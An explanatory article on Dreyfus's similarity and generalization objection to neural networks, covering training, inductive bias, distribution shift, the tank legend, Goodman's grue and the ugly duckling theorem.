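# Dreyfus's Similarity and Generalization Objection to Neural Networks

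## What does it mean for a neural network to generalize?

The similarity and generalization objection is an argument about artificial neural networks, the computer systems that learn from examples and underlie most of today's AI. The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus put it forward from the late 1980s on, partly with his brother Stuart. They argued that a trained network treats new cases according to similarities that come from its design and training, and that nothing guarantees these are the similarities people use. When they differ, a network can pass every test its makers thought of and still get the next case wrong by human standards.

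Dreyfus (1929–2017) taught philosophy at MIT and then, from 1968, at the University of California, Berkeley. He worked mainly on phenomenology, a branch of European philosophy that studies how people experience and handle the world. He began criticizing AI in 1965, in a paper for the RAND Corporation that likened AI research to alchemy (Harvard Department of Philosophy, *In Memoriam*, 2017). The paper grew into his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. In those years he was criticizing symbolic AI, in which researchers wrote down facts as explicit symbols, with rules for combining them. Dreyfus thought that common sense is mostly know-how and that nobody would manage to spell it out this way. His regular co-author was his brother, a Berkeley professor of industrial engineering and operations research (University of California Academic Senate, *In Memoriam Hubert Dreyfus*). When neural networks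 returned to favour in the 1980s, the brothers welcomed them, with reservations. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1988) traced the troubles of symbolic AI to the false assumption that every domain of life must have a theory, and noted that networks do not depend on it. The brothers still suspected that networks were merely getting "a deserved chance to fail", because a network has to generalize, and it is unclear what would make it do so as people do.

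### How a network learns from examples

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections. Each unit holds a number, called its activation, and passes it on to other units. Each connection has a weight, which scales the number it carries. Input units take in the case at hand, such as the brightness of each point in a picture, and output units give the response. Hidden units lie between the two. The network's architecture is its fixed layout of units, layers and permitted connections.

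A neural network stores what it has learned in the strengths of its connections. Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, took this description from Paul Smolensky, one of the researchers who revived networks in the 1980s. Storing knowledge this way distinguishes networks from the older symbolic AI, in which a programmer would write a rule such as "if the figure is a square, answer yes", and anyone could read it in the code. A trained network contains a long list of numbers instead, and it may take a lot of work to find out what rule, if any, they represent.

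Supervised training is the usual way of setting those numbers. A trainer collects pairs, each made up of an input and the output that the trainer considers correct. The strengths start out random, so the first outputs are worthless. For each pair the training program compares the network's output with the desired one and computes the error. It then works backwards from the output units and calculates, for every connection, how much the error would rise or fall if that connection were slightly stronger. Finally it shifts each strength a little in the direction that makes the error smaller:

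new strength = old strength − step size × (rate at which the error grows with that strength)

Researchers call the backward calculation backpropagation. Training repeats the cycle over the whole collection of pairs, often a great many times.

Dreyfus's illustration was NETtalk, an early network that turned printed text into speech. Its trainers supplied several pages of text and, for every string of seven characters, the correct pronunciation of the middle letter, but no pronunciation rules. At first the network's reading sounded like noise, but after many hours of training it was easy for a native speaker to understand.

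### Why the test uses new cases

A low error on the training pairs is little evidence that a network generalizes, because a program that simply stored every pair could reproduce them all and still have no output for a new input. Researchers therefore set aside some examples before training and test the trained network only on those.

Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, describe accurate prediction on new data as the core of generalization in statistical machine learning. They note that researchers use the word for the process of forming a rule from examples, the resulting rule, and the application of that rule to new cases. Here it has the last sense, and means what a trained system does with inputs that were not in its training set. By this definition, any network that responds to new inputs generalizes in some way, and the only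 question is whether it does so in the way somebody wanted.

It also matters how much the new cases differ from the training cases. Frank Rosenblatt, who built some of the first networks, which he called perceptrons, recognized this in 1962. In a passage that Dreyfus and Dreyfus reproduce, he reserved the term "pure generalization" for tests in which the new pattern activates none of the sensory elements that earlier patterns of its class had activated. For example, a network trained on squares in one corner of the visual field might be tested on a square in the opposite corner. The simplest perceptrons could not do this, though they did respectably when the test pattern was nearly identical to one from training. Reporting only that a network "works on new examples" does not distinguish between these two kinds of test.

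Most of the mathematics of learning assumes that new cases resemble the old ones in a specific sense, namely that training cases and later cases are drawn independently from the same probability distribution. Under that assumption, theorists can sometimes prove guarantees about how well a learned rule will do on new cases. In "probably approximately correct" learning, the guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of the training examples, the learned rule errs on at most a fraction ε of new cases. This guarantee covers only new cases from the same distribution, a condition that is easy to overlook.

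### Red squares and blue circles

Suppose a trainer shows a network many pictures of red squares, labelled "yes", and many pictures of blue circles, labelled "no", until its error drops to zero. The network also correctly labels all of the hundred red squares and blue circles that the trainer held back from training. Someone then shows it a blue square.

The network will answer "yes" if it has learned to classify by shape and "no" if it has learned to classify by colour. Both rules fit the training data and the held-out pictures perfectly, because both sets contain only red squares and blue circles. Another million pictures of the same two kinds would not distinguish between the rules.

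Shape and colour are not even the only candidates. With two colours and two shapes there are four kinds of picture, and so 2⁴ = 16 ways of assigning "yes" and "no" to them. Training settles the answer for two of the kinds, which leaves 2² = 4 rules standing:

| Rule | Red square (in training) | Blue circle (in training) | Blue square (new) | Red circle (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go by shape | yes | no | yes | no |
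| Go by colour | yes | no | no | yes |
| "Yes" to anything red or square | yes | no | yes | yes |
| "Yes" only to what is both red and square | yes | no | no | no |

Two of the four rules give "yes" for the blue square, and the other two give "no". Real pictures also vary in ways such as size, position, brightness and texture, and each of these differences adds to the number of rules that fit the training data. A trainer who had shape in mind will call the answer "no" a mistake, but that answer is consistent with the training data.

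The network will still give an answer. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one extension of the data over others that fit equally well. This bias can come from the architecture, how the pictures are turned into numbers, the random starting connection strengths or the training procedure. Bias in this sense is not a fault, because a learner without any would have no basis for either answer.

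One source of bias is a limit on the network's hypothesis space, which is the set of input-output rules it can learn. Suppose a network's only input is the figure's colour. Its hypothesis space includes "go by colour" but not "go by shape". If the trainer adds blue squares labelled "yes" to the training set, the network cannot learn to tell them from blue circles, because both produce the same input. It will get one or the other wrong however long it trains. A network that receives the whole picture may have all four rules of the table in its hypothesis space, but it will still be biased towards one of them when it classifies the blue square.

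Designers can impose such limits on purpose. Dreyfus and Dreyfus describe how network researchers of the 1980s decided in advance which generalizations were acceptable and then tried to build architectures that could produce no others. If only "go by shape" and "go by colour" are possible, one blue square labelled "yes" is enough to select "go by shape". If all four rules are possible, "yes to anything red or square" also fits, and the trainer needs a red circle labelled "no" to exclude it.

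People also have to infer rules from examples that fit more than one rule, and they usually do so without noticing. The Dreyfus brothers mention the "continue this sequence" questions in intelligence tests. Every such question has more than one possible answer, yet most people agree on which answer is simple and reasonable. Human-like generalization, in this sense, means extending examples to new cases as most people would. How people do this can depend on the situation. Someone matching paint would probably group the blue square with the blue circles, while someone looking for tiles that fit together would probably group it with the red squares. Ilievski and colleagues cite a classic finding by Labov that people could call the same vessel a bowl or a vase depending on whether the context suggested soup or flowers.

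### Representations

When a picture enters the network, the hidden units take on a pattern of activity, which is the network's representation of the picture. The pattern is a list of numbers, so one can measure the distance between two patterns. This distance indicates how similarly the network treats the two pictures. If the blue square produces a pattern close to those of the red squares and far from those of the blue circles, the output will tend to be "yes".

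This gives a more exact meaning to a sentence that is otherwise easy to nod through. Dreyfus (2002), in *Intelligence without representation*, writes that once a trainer has paired an input with an output, similar inputs will produce the same or similar output. A blue square is similar to a red square and also similar to a blue circle. What counts for the output is similarity as the network's own representation has it. (The "representation" in Dreyfus's title is something else, a symbol or stored description in the mind that stands for a thing in the world. He thought skilled action could do without those, and he took networks as support for the view.)

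A representation need not contain separate units for colour and shape. Dreyfus and Dreyfus discuss a network that Geoffrey Hinton trained on family relationships. Some of its hidden units came to correspond roughly to features people use for families, such as generation and nationality, but most had no meaning that anyone could name. The network learned its associations from some random starting connection strengths without any obvious use of the everyday features. Dreyfus reports that researchers who examined NETtalk also found no higher-order features that appeared consistently when training began from different connection strengths. These networks were small, and the findings do not settle what larger ones contain, but they show that networks can produce correct outputs with quite different internal arrangements. Two networks with the same architecture, trained on the same red squares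 and blue circles, could both classify all the training examples correctly but classify a blue square differently.

### When the cases change, and when training starts earlier

Such a disagreement stays hidden as long as the only pictures are red squares and blue circles. It appears under distribution shift, a difference between the kinds of cases a system was trained on and those it is later given. Suppose the trainer wanted pictures classified by shape, and the network classifies them by colour instead. It is right about every red square and blue circle. If all four kinds of picture become equally common, the same network gets the blue squares and red circles wrong, and its accuracy drops from 100 to 50 per cent, the level of chance. The guarantees of learning theory do not help here. Ilievski and colleagues note that the formal theories cover such cases only minimally, and that no guarantee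 is available in general.

So far the network has started from random strengths and trained only on squares and circles. Developers now commonly build large AI systems in stages. The first stage, pretraining, is training on a very large, general body of data, such as text from across the internet or millions of pictures with captions, before any particular task. Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained network on a smaller, more specific set of examples. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article about an international scientific assessment, improvements in AI capabilities increasingly come from refining models for specific tasks after their main training.

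When a network that has already trained on millions of varied pictures is fine-tuned on twenty red squares and twenty blue circles, its representation may already give more weight to colour or to shape, because one or the other was useful for earlier pictures and captions. Using what was learned on one task or body of data to do another is called transfer. Ilievski and colleagues see a partial likeness to people here. A person can learn a new category from a few examples by drawing on a lifetime of experience, and reusing learned representations across tasks mimics some of this. The forty pictures still fit all four rules in the table, but pretraining changes which of those rules the network is more likely to learn from them. This now depends largely on data that the person doing the fine-tuning may never have looked at.

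## What did Dreyfus argue?

Hubert Dreyfus set out the objection in four texts between 1988 and 2002, two of them written with his brother Stuart. The brothers first stated it in 1988, in the last pages of a history of AI's two rival research programmes. Hubert expanded it in 1992 in the new introduction to his book, where he says that "we" in the pages on networks includes Stuart, whose contributions to them he calls indispensable. In the same year, *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus 1992) tied the objection to the brothers' theory of how people become experts. In the 2002 paper, Hubert tries to explain why people generalize alike.

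The question "What counts as the same type?" appears in all four texts. The brothers had welcomed neural networks because networks required no theory of a skill, but they thought this openness was also the problem. In the paper on experts, they wrote that a network able to associate any input with any output runs into a variation of the common-sense problem that had defeated symbolic AI.

### The argument in steps

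Put together from the four texts, the argument runs as follows.

1. An intelligent network must generalize. After enough examples of inputs that go with one output, it should give that output for further inputs of the same type.
2. Everything is similar to everything else, and different from it, in indefinitely many ways. The examples therefore leave open what "the same type" is.
3. Something other than the examples has to settle it, such as the network's architecture, its starting connection strengths or the training procedure.
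4. If the designer leaves the network open to every kind of generalization, there is no reason to expect it to arrive at the human one.
5. If the designer permits only generalizations chosen in advance, the network will be right only in the contexts the designer had in mind. Much of human intelligence consists in generalizing to suit the context.
6. People generalize alike because they share a brain structure, a body, and needs that determine what counts as success.
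7. A network that lacks these things is therefore very unlikely to generalize as people do.

Few network researchers would dispute the first three steps. The four rules that fit the red squares and blue circles are a small example of step 2. Step 6 is a hypothesis about people, and it could be true even if step 7 is false. Even if bodies and needs explain why people agree with one another, a network might reach the same generalizations in another way, such as by learning from an enormous record of what people say and do. Dreyfus has to assume that no other way is likely to work. He supports this assumption mostly by describing how alien a network without a body would be.

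### An unexpected answer need not be a failure

A designer usually has a definition of the type in mind and considers the network successful when it extends its training to other instances of that type. If the network does something else, such as answering "no" to the blue square, one could say that it has failed to generalize. Dreyfus and Dreyfus point out that one could equally say it had been using a different definition of the type all along, and that the new case revealed the difference.

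Dreyfus thought some definitions of generalization were better than others, and he judged them by whether the network could get along among people. In *A Phenomenology of Skill Acquisition*, an essay that parallels the 2002 paper, he allows that someone might regard a network that generalizes differently from humans as "an alien sort of intelligence". But it would still be unable to learn human skills or find its way about in the human world. In his 1992 book, he says people would call such a device stupid.

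### The designer's dilemma

Researchers were at first pleased that a network began as a blank slate, because nobody had to build intelligence into it before training. According to Dreyfus, they then struggled to make networks generalize as humans do, which forced them to recognize that a network needs a suitable limit on what it can learn. He cites a 1992 paper by Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat on the "bias/variance dilemma". Roughly, a learner flexible enough to fit anything gives answers that vary with the particular examples it was trained on, while a restricted learner varies less but makes systematic errors wherever the restriction is wrong.

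The Dreyfus brothers accept that a hypothesis space chosen in advance works for toy problems, where nobody disputes what a reasonable generalization is, but they do not credit the network with the success. Suppose the designer permits only "go by shape" and "go by colour", and training selects shape. The network will then be good at finding tiles that fit together. If someone uses it to match paint, it will still go by shape, whereas a person would switch to colour. In the brothers' terms, the network exhibits the intelligence that the designer built in for one context but lacks the common sense to adapt to another.

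Dreyfus argues that supplying the context as a further input would not solve the problem, because the network would then have to work out which facts about the context matter, which is just as hard. He imagines a baseball manager who consults a computer full of statistics and sends in a substitute batter, who wins the game. The team's owner complains that the substitute had the lower batting average. The manager answers that the substitute had the higher average in day games, and this was a day game. The owner replies that he did worse against left-handed pitchers, and the pitcher was left-handed. More statistics would not settle the dispute, because knowing which facts are relevant requires knowing what sort of situation this is, and that requires recalling the relevant past situations. Dreyfus calls this the circularity of relevance.

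David Chapman and Leslie Pack Kaelbling had proposed a procedure for learning which features are relevant. It starts by treating none as relevant and adds a feature when the statistics show that it makes a difference. Dreyfus objects that a feature may matter only in combination with others, and twenty yes-or-no features already have 2²⁰ combinations, more than a million. A feature may also matter in some situations and not in others, so the program would need separate statistics for each situation. But he grants that the brain probably does "something vaguely of this sort", with far more adjustable connections than any computer he could foresee. This part of his objection therefore depends on how large computers can get.

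### Same training, different networks

A network has so many adjustable connection strengths that even tens of thousands of correct responses do not determine them all. Dreyfus and Dreyfus infer that two networks can agree on every training case but differ "completely" in their responses to new inputs. If no two networks generalize similarly, they argue, there is little reason to trust any particular one. They were suspicious of the success stories of the time for the same reason, since researchers tried many networks with different architectures and settings and publicized the one that did best on additional test cases.

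The argument shows that networks can diverge, but not how often or by how much, since two quite different sets of connection strengths may compute the same rule. The brothers gave no measurements of this divergence in the paper, and the evidence Dreyfus had elsewhere, from NETtalk, concerned the networks' internal features.

They had overreached once before on a related point, arguing in 1988 that hidden units do not pick out stable features of a subject, because one more correction would change what the units respond to. Dreyfus withdrew this argument in a note four years later. He wrote that it begged the question, since a network that had found the right features would need no more corrections.

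Human experts tend to agree about what to do, even though each has met different cases in a different order. One explanation, which Dreyfus and Dreyfus associate with the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, is that experts store thousands of cases in memory and look up the most similar ones. The brothers reply that this leaves open which measure of similarity to use.

In their own explanation, beginners learn rules and concepts from a teacher, as chess players learn about control of the centre, and this leaves the beginners' brains in similar states. Experience then modifies the connections until the rules no longer describe what the brain is doing. Experts' brains differ by then, but rarely so much that they respond to a situation in totally different ways. A network that learned the concepts first and only then trained on cases might likewise avoid arbitrary generalization.

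This proposal weakens the designer's dilemma. The recommended starting point comes from earlier learning, so it is neither a blank slate nor a fixed list of permitted generalizations. The brothers thought the obstacle was practical, because nobody knew how to give a network a concept such as "weakness on the king's side", which players learn from many positions and cannot define. The dilemma as Dreyfus stated it also does not cover pretraining, which lets a network start from earlier learning, though usually from large numbers of examples rather than a teacher's rules.

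### What the trainer contributes

Dreyfus argues that in supervised training the person who picks the examples "is furnishing the intelligence", and that the network merely captures it in connection strengths. The network cannot recognize when what it has learned no longer applies. A person has to notice the failure and change the outputs or supply new cases.

Dreyfus's example is the 1973 energy crisis, which he attributes to OPEC, the organization of oil-exporting countries. He does not describe a particular network, but one can imagine a network trained on the preceding years to advise a company on buying fuel. After the crisis, it would keep giving advice suited to cheap oil. Retraining might not help at once, because even the trainer may not know which responses are now correct. Dreyfus concludes from this that networks' ability to learn is "almost illusory".

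That seems too strong. The trainer's answers cover only the training cases, so the responses to new cases come from the network itself, and the rest of Dreyfus's argument depends on this. People had no ready answers to the oil shock either. A narrower point still holds. People can notice that their experience no longer applies and look for another way to cope, whereas a network trained once on labelled cases has no way of detecting this.

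Dreyfus saw a partial remedy in reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and receives a numerical reward or penalty for each instead of the correct answer. For example, a device learning the shortest way across a city makes the trip repeatedly, gradually estimates how far each intersection is from the destination, and comes to prefer turns that lead to closer intersections. If the environment changes, the rewards and penalties change too, and the device adapts without an expert to correct it.

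He called this "a small step in the right direction". He thought it did not solve the generalization problem, because a system will also meet situations it never tried, and in those it is no better off than a supervised network. Someone also has to write the rule that sets the reward for each step. In games and shortest-path problems, the task determines that rule. Most of life has no such rule, and people do not need one, because their needs, desires and emotions give them a direct sense of whether their behaviour is appropriate.

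The success of one backgammon program did not fit this picture very well. The program had played hundreds of thousands of games against itself and reached the level of a good human tournament player. It had to judge many positions it had never seen, and Dreyfus reports that its success surprised its designer. He suggests in a note that accurate generalization may not be essential in backgammon. He may be right, but he offers no independent way to tell which domains require it, and without one, any success could be dismissed as showing only that the domain was easy.

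### Why people generalize alike

If examples never settle what the type is, people should have the same trouble as networks. Dreyfus raised this puzzle himself in 2002 and answered it with ideas from Maurice Merleau-Ponty, a French phenomenologist who made the body central to his account of perception. Dreyfus thought the human body limits the possible generalizations in three ways.

Dreyfus puts brain architecture first because it restricts the possible responses to an input before any learning takes place. He mentions the perceptual constancies that the Gestalt psychologists studied, such as seeing a person as the same size as they walk away. The perceptual system supplies these from the start, as though it had already learned them.

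The order and frequency of experience also affect how a network generalizes. The trainer determines both in supervised learning, but for a creature that learns by itself, they depend on how its body interacts with the world. Things within reach attract a child's attention early and often, so how they can be reached and gripped becomes an obvious source of similarities that all people share.

The remaining constraint is satisfaction. Two situations count as similar if the same response moves the agent towards satisfaction in both. A researcher who uses reinforcement learning has to define success for the system, but a person can often feel when they are succeeding. In an example Dreyfus borrows from Merleau-Ponty, a visitor to a gallery moves back and forth to find the best distance for seeing a picture. The visitor senses whether the view is getting better or worse without knowing the right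 distance beforehand.

Dreyfus writes that these constraints "may be all that is needed" to explain why people generalize in roughly the same way. He was not quite settled on the list. In the parallel essay he refers to "at least three ways", and the earlier texts give more weight to culture. The 1988 paper mentions goals that people pick up from their culture, and the 1992 paper on experts mentions socialization.

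Each of the three has a counterpart in an ordinary network, which has an architecture, a set of training cases that arrive in some order and proportion, and an error or reward that defines success. So Dreyfus and the network researchers could agree on what kinds of things determine how a system generalizes. They would disagree about whether a network needs the human versions of them, as Dreyfus thought it did. He describes a network with no up or down, no front or back, no direction in which it moves more easily and no feelings about its failures, and finds it hard to imagine anything more alien to human life. He does not consider that a network might acquire some of these human traits indirectly, through its training data. People mostly take photographs the right way up, from about eye level, of things that interest them, so a network trained on photographs learns from images that reflect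 those habits.

### The tank story

Both 1992 texts illustrate the objection with the same story. The army wanted a network to recognize tanks half hidden among trees. Researchers photographed a forest without tanks and then with them, and trained the network to tell the two sets apart. It also succeeded on pictures they had kept out of training. To make sure, they took more photographs in the same forest, but this time the network could not tell the difference. Eventually someone noticed that the original pictures without tanks were taken on a cloudy day and those with tanks on a sunny one, so the network had learned to recognize shadows.

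Dreyfus and Dreyfus call the tank story a "legend" in their paper, but in his book Dreyfus presents it as fact, in nearly the same words. He concludes in the book that a network must share people's common-sense understanding of the world, whereas the paper argues that it must share the size, architecture, initial connections and socialization of the human brain. Neither conclusion follows from the story, because the researchers could have fixed this network by photographing the forest, with and without tanks, in both kinds of weather.

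The writer Gwern Branwen looked for the story's origin and concluded, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, that it probably never happened. The versions he collected differ in almost every detail, including the decade, the country, whose tanks they were, and whether the network had picked up clouds, shadows, the time of day or a difference in film processing. One person recalled that the version they heard in 1984 was about pigeons. People who give a source for the story cite other retellings, often Dreyfus's. A BBC documentary series broadcast a similar story in November 1991, which Branwen takes as a sign that Dreyfus was telling it by then.

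Branwen found real research on tanks. Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall worked in the early 1960s on recognizing tanks in aerial photographs and published a paper in 1964. They reported no such failure, and Kanal later recalled that the method worked well enough for the army to classify the final reports. Their processing also seems to have removed differences in overall brightness. The story probably began with a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In a 2013 email, he recalled attending a talk in Los Angeles about fifty years earlier, where someone showed a network that detected tanks. Fredkin suggested from the audience that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Branwen supposes that the network was Kanal and Randall's and that later retellings turned Fredkin's suggestion into a discovery. This is conjecture, but it fits the dates, and nobody has produced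 a better source.

The argument does not need the story, because step 2 requires only that different rules can fit the same examples, and the blue square shows this. The story did support a further claim, that networks in practice learn rules their trainers did not intend, and it was the only supposedly real case of this in the two 1992 texts. Branwen gives better evidence by quoting the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, whose group trained a classifier on photographs of 54 classes of insects preserved in alcohol. Student workers had photographed one class at a time, and the bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day. The classifier did surprisingly well, but the researchers then checked which parts of the pictures it was using and found that it relied on the bubbles rather than the insects.

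### How strong the claims are

Dreyfus did not hold all of this with equal confidence, and the evidence that would count against him differs from claim to claim.

| Claim | How firmly he puts it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| An unexpected answer may come from a different definition of the type | Plainly, in all four texts | A standard of similarity that does not depend on anyone's interests or habits |
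| A network without suitable limits will not generalize as people do | Firmly: nobody can "confidently" expect it | Networks with few built-in limits that regularly extend new patterns as people do |
| Networks trained on the same cases can differ completely on new ones | As a possibility, though he reasons as if it were normal | Many networks with different starting strengths that agree on unusual new inputs |
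| A network must share the brain's size, architecture and starting connections | With a "perhaps" in 1988 and in the book, without one in the paper on experts | Human-like generalization in a network built quite unlike a brain |
| A supervised network cannot tell when what it has learned does not apply | Firmly | A network that reliably detects such cases and recovers without new labels |
| A network without a body will not see the similarities people see | "The odds are overwhelming" | A network without a body whose judgments match people's even on cases unlike its training data |

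These claims leave open whether human-like AI is possible. In his book, Dreyfus accepted that people could in principle understand the brain's mechanisms and duplicate them in hardware, at least for restricted domains. But he thought substantial progress was highly unlikely in the foreseeable future, because too little was known about the brain and computer memories were too small.

Dreyfus and his brother made an exception for chess, where they saw "no obvious theoretical reason" why networks could not succeed. Biological needs play little or no part in the game, and the social behaviour that people learn by imitation hardly matters. A network that beats every human player is therefore not evidence against their argument. Everyday tasks such as recognizing household objects or following a conversation are a better test because, on their view, human needs and habits determine what counts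 as similar in those tasks.

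## Is there a fact about which things are similar?

Dreyfus's argument depends on the premise that everything is similar to everything else, and different from it, in indefinitely many ways. He offers little support for this premise. In the 2002 paper, he introduces it with Merleau-Ponty's criticism of older theories of perception. Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, had written that when someone sees one side of an object, similar objects from the past come to mind and shape what the person expects the other side to be like. But experiences can be similar in many ways, so similarity alone cannot explain why one memory comes to mind rather than another.

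Dreyfus's objection might fail even if there are indefinitely many similarities between things. Only a few of them might be objectively important, and a network without a body might find those as well as a person can. The dispute is old. In a passage of Plato's *Protagoras* that the blog Evolving Thoughts reproduces, Protagoras says that even white resembles black in some respect, so one could prove all things alike if one chose. He adds that it is unfair to call things alike because of a small point of likeness, but he does not explain what makes a point of likeness small.

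### Green and grue

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the problem its best-known modern form in his book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Every emerald examined so far has been green, and people conclude that all emeralds are green. Goodman defined another word, "grue", using a time t, say midnight tonight. A thing is grue if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. An emerald doesn't have to change colour to be grue. Every emerald examined so far is grue as well as green, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first emerald dug up tomorrow will be green on one hypothesis and blue on the other.

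Goodman argued that whether a word's definition mentions a date depends on which words we start with, so the date in the definition of "grue" doesn't show that the word is artificial. He used a companion word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before t and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with these two words would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and bleen otherwise", and would think that our word was the one that needed a date. The two vocabularies are not perfectly symmetrical in practice, because green things reflect particular wavelengths of light, and anyone who wanted to keep "grue" on a par with "green" would have to rewrite optics to match.

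Predictions of this odd kind occasionally come true. Before 23 March 1962, every test of the gas xenon fitted both the rule "xenon never reacts" and the rule "xenon does not react before 23 March 1962 but does from then on". That day the chemist Neil Bartlett combined xenon with platinum hexafluoride and obtained a compound. The reaction happened because of the reagent he used, not because of the date.

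Goodman thought that people prefer "green" to "grue" because they have a long record of using "green" in predictions and none of using "grue". That record is a fact about human practice rather than about emeralds, so a learner that knew only the emeralds would have no reason to share the preference. A learner that also had records of human speech might learn it.

### Similar for whom?

Goodman broadened this criticism in his 1970 essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity", which appeared in French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (Goodman, 2020). He writes that the future will certainly be like the past in some way, but that this does not help anyone predict it. Suppose an experimenter measures the pressure and volume of some material, and the results lie on a straight line. The next result would resemble the earlier ones whether or not it fell on that line, because one can always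 draw some curve through all the points.

He also describes luggage at an airport check-in desk. A bystander may notice the bags' shape, size and colour, while the pilot cares about their weight and the owner about their destination. Which bags are alike depends on who is comparing them and why. Another example has three glasses, two containing a colourless liquid and one a bright red liquid. The first two look most alike, but the first holds water, the second hydrochloric acid and the third water with vegetable dye. A thirsty person should group the first with the third. Even musical pitch, which seems to vary along a single dimension, can be ordered in more than one way. Middle C is closer in frequency to the D beside it than to the C an octave higher, but it is far from obvious that middle C is more similar to the D.

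Goodman compares similarity to motion, which also makes sense only relative to something. But to say that two bags are similar in weight is only to say that they weigh about the same, so the word "similar" is superfluous. Goodman still regards similarity as indispensable in everyday life, and grants that it is definite enough once the context is clear. His argument therefore leaves room for facts about similarity within a context, since a pilot who groups two bags by weight can be wrong about what they weigh.

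### The ugly duckling theorem

In the 1960s, the physicist and pattern-recognition researcher Satosi Watanabe proved a theorem that challenges the idea that two things are more alike the more properties they share. He named it after Andersen's story "The Ugly Duckling" because it seems to imply that an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other. Blumson works through the proof in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*

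A red square, a blue square, a blue circle and a red circle can form 2⁴ = 16 groups, including the empty group, because each object is either in a group or out of it. If membership of each group counts as a property, every pair of objects shares the same number of properties. That number is 2² = 4, because a group containing both objects can include or leave out each of the other two.

| Object | The four groups it shares with the blue square |
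|---|---|
| Red square | squares; things that are red or square; things that are blue or square; all four |
| Blue circle | blue things; things that are blue or square; things that are blue or circular; all four |
| Red circle | things that are exactly one of red and square; things that are red or square; things that are blue or circular; all four |

Each member of a pair also belongs to four groups that exclude the other. If resemblance is the number of shared groups divided by the number that contain at least one of the pair, every pair scores 4/12, or one third. With n objects, a pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² groups and the score is still one third. Goodman counts the same way in his essay but leaves out the empty group, so four objects have 15 properties between them.

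One might exclude "exactly one of red and square" as not a real property, but which figures are similar would then depend on which properties we kept. If only red, blue, square and circular count, the blue square shares one property with the red square, one with the blue circle and none with the red circle. We can instead call a figure "mixed" if it is exactly one of red and square, and "plain" otherwise. If only red, blue, mixed and plain count, the blue square shares no property with the red square, which is red and plain, but shares one with the red circle, which is red and mixed. "Mixed" may seem to be constructed from colour and shape, but someone who started with the other vocabulary could define a square as a figure that is either red and plain or blue and mixed. This is the same problem as grue. According to the pattern-recognition blog 37steps, anyone who works with a given set of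 features is biased towards that set.

The ordinary list also makes the blue square exactly as similar to the red square as to the blue circle, unless we weight shape and colour differently.

Dreyfus needs only the much weaker claim that the training examples do not settle which similarities matter, and most people would reject the theorem's assumption that every grouping counts equally. Blumson finds the theorem's conclusion absurd and looks for the faulty assumption. Cutting down the list of properties is hard. If only the most specific descriptions count as properties, no two different objects share any, and every pair scores zero. If every property that something actually has counts, every pair scores one third again. He argues that a well-known intermediate proposal by the philosopher David Armstrong fails too. His own solution is to keep all the properties but give more weight to those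 that are more natural or important. This leaves open where the weights come from and whether a non-human learner could have the same ones.

### Weights from evolution or from the world

The American philosopher W. V. Quine thought that people are born with some of the weights. Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, connected the grue puzzle to people's "innate flair" for natural kinds. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. Quine says that without some such prior "spacing of qualities" (quoted in the encyclopedia article *Natural kind*), nobody could ever acquire a habit, because everything would be equally like everything else. This is the point about inductive bias again, applied to animals.

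Quine supposed that natural selection had produced this spacing, to the extent that it fits the regularities of nature and leads to reasonably successful expectations. In a passage reprinted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he adds that a person's sense of similarity changes with age, that the person acquires new ones, and that science eventually introduces standards far removed from the animal sense of similarity. A dolphin looks like a shark, for example, but a biologist classes it with the mammals.

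This account partly supports and partly undermines Dreyfus's objection. If our spacing of qualities survived because it helped our ancestors predict the world, then a network trained to predict the same world might acquire much of the same spacing without having a body. But selection worked on creatures with particular senses and needs. Human colour vision depends on three kinds of light-sensitive cell, so surfaces that reflect quite different mixtures of wavelengths can look identical to us. An instrument that recorded the whole spectrum would tell them apart, and a learner using it would have no reason to call them the same colour unless it had also learned something about people. Dreyfus's claim is therefore more plausible for similarities that depend on human eyes or human wants than for those that would help any learner predict the world.

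John McCarthy, one of the founders of symbolic AI, wrote in *Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987) that successful AI would require solving some philosophical problems and evading others, and that this one seemed to be one to evade. A designer can evade it by picking the features by hand, but then faces the designer's dilemma.

Realists about natural kinds think that the structure of the world determines at least some of the weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry *Natural Kinds* (2008) defines a natural kind as a grouping that reflects the structure of the natural world rather than human interests and actions. The chemical elements are a standard example. A learner that knew nothing about people could still discover that pure samples of gold melt at the same temperature, and it would predict more if it grouped them together. If realists are right, human and non-human learners should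 agree on at least these kinds. The "natural abstraction hypothesis" in AI alignment is the related idea that many different learners will settle on the same concepts because those concepts fit the structure of the world.

Few of Dreyfus's examples are much like gold. A tank is a tank largely because of what people built it to do, and the shadows in the forest are just as real as the tanks. Physics does not help either, because, as Blumson points out, everyday objects do not usually resemble each other in fundamental physical properties such as charge and mass. Even within science, nature may support more than one grouping. Hacking (2007), in *Natural Kinds*, mentions that biologists can classify by form and function or by evolutionary history. He defends Goodman against the charge of ignoring nature. On his reading, facts about nature often make a class relevant to somebody, but the only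 general thing to say about such classes is that they are relevant for one purpose or another.

### What psychologists found

The psychologist Roger Shepard proposed in 1987 that generalization follows a universal law. He represented stimuli such as colours or shapes as points in a "psychological space", with stimuli closer together when people or animals generalize more between them. He found that the probability of generalizing falls off roughly exponentially with distance, in proportion to e^(−kd), where d is the distance and k a constant. For example, a learner that carries a response over to a new colour half the time at a distance of one unit will do so a quarter of the time at two units and an eighth at three.

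Shepard also explained why the curve should have this shape. A learner that finds one berry edible knows that the berry lies in a region of the space where things are edible, but not how far the region extends. Nearby points are more likely than distant ones to lie inside it. He thought the same reasoning might apply to all creatures that perceive and learn.

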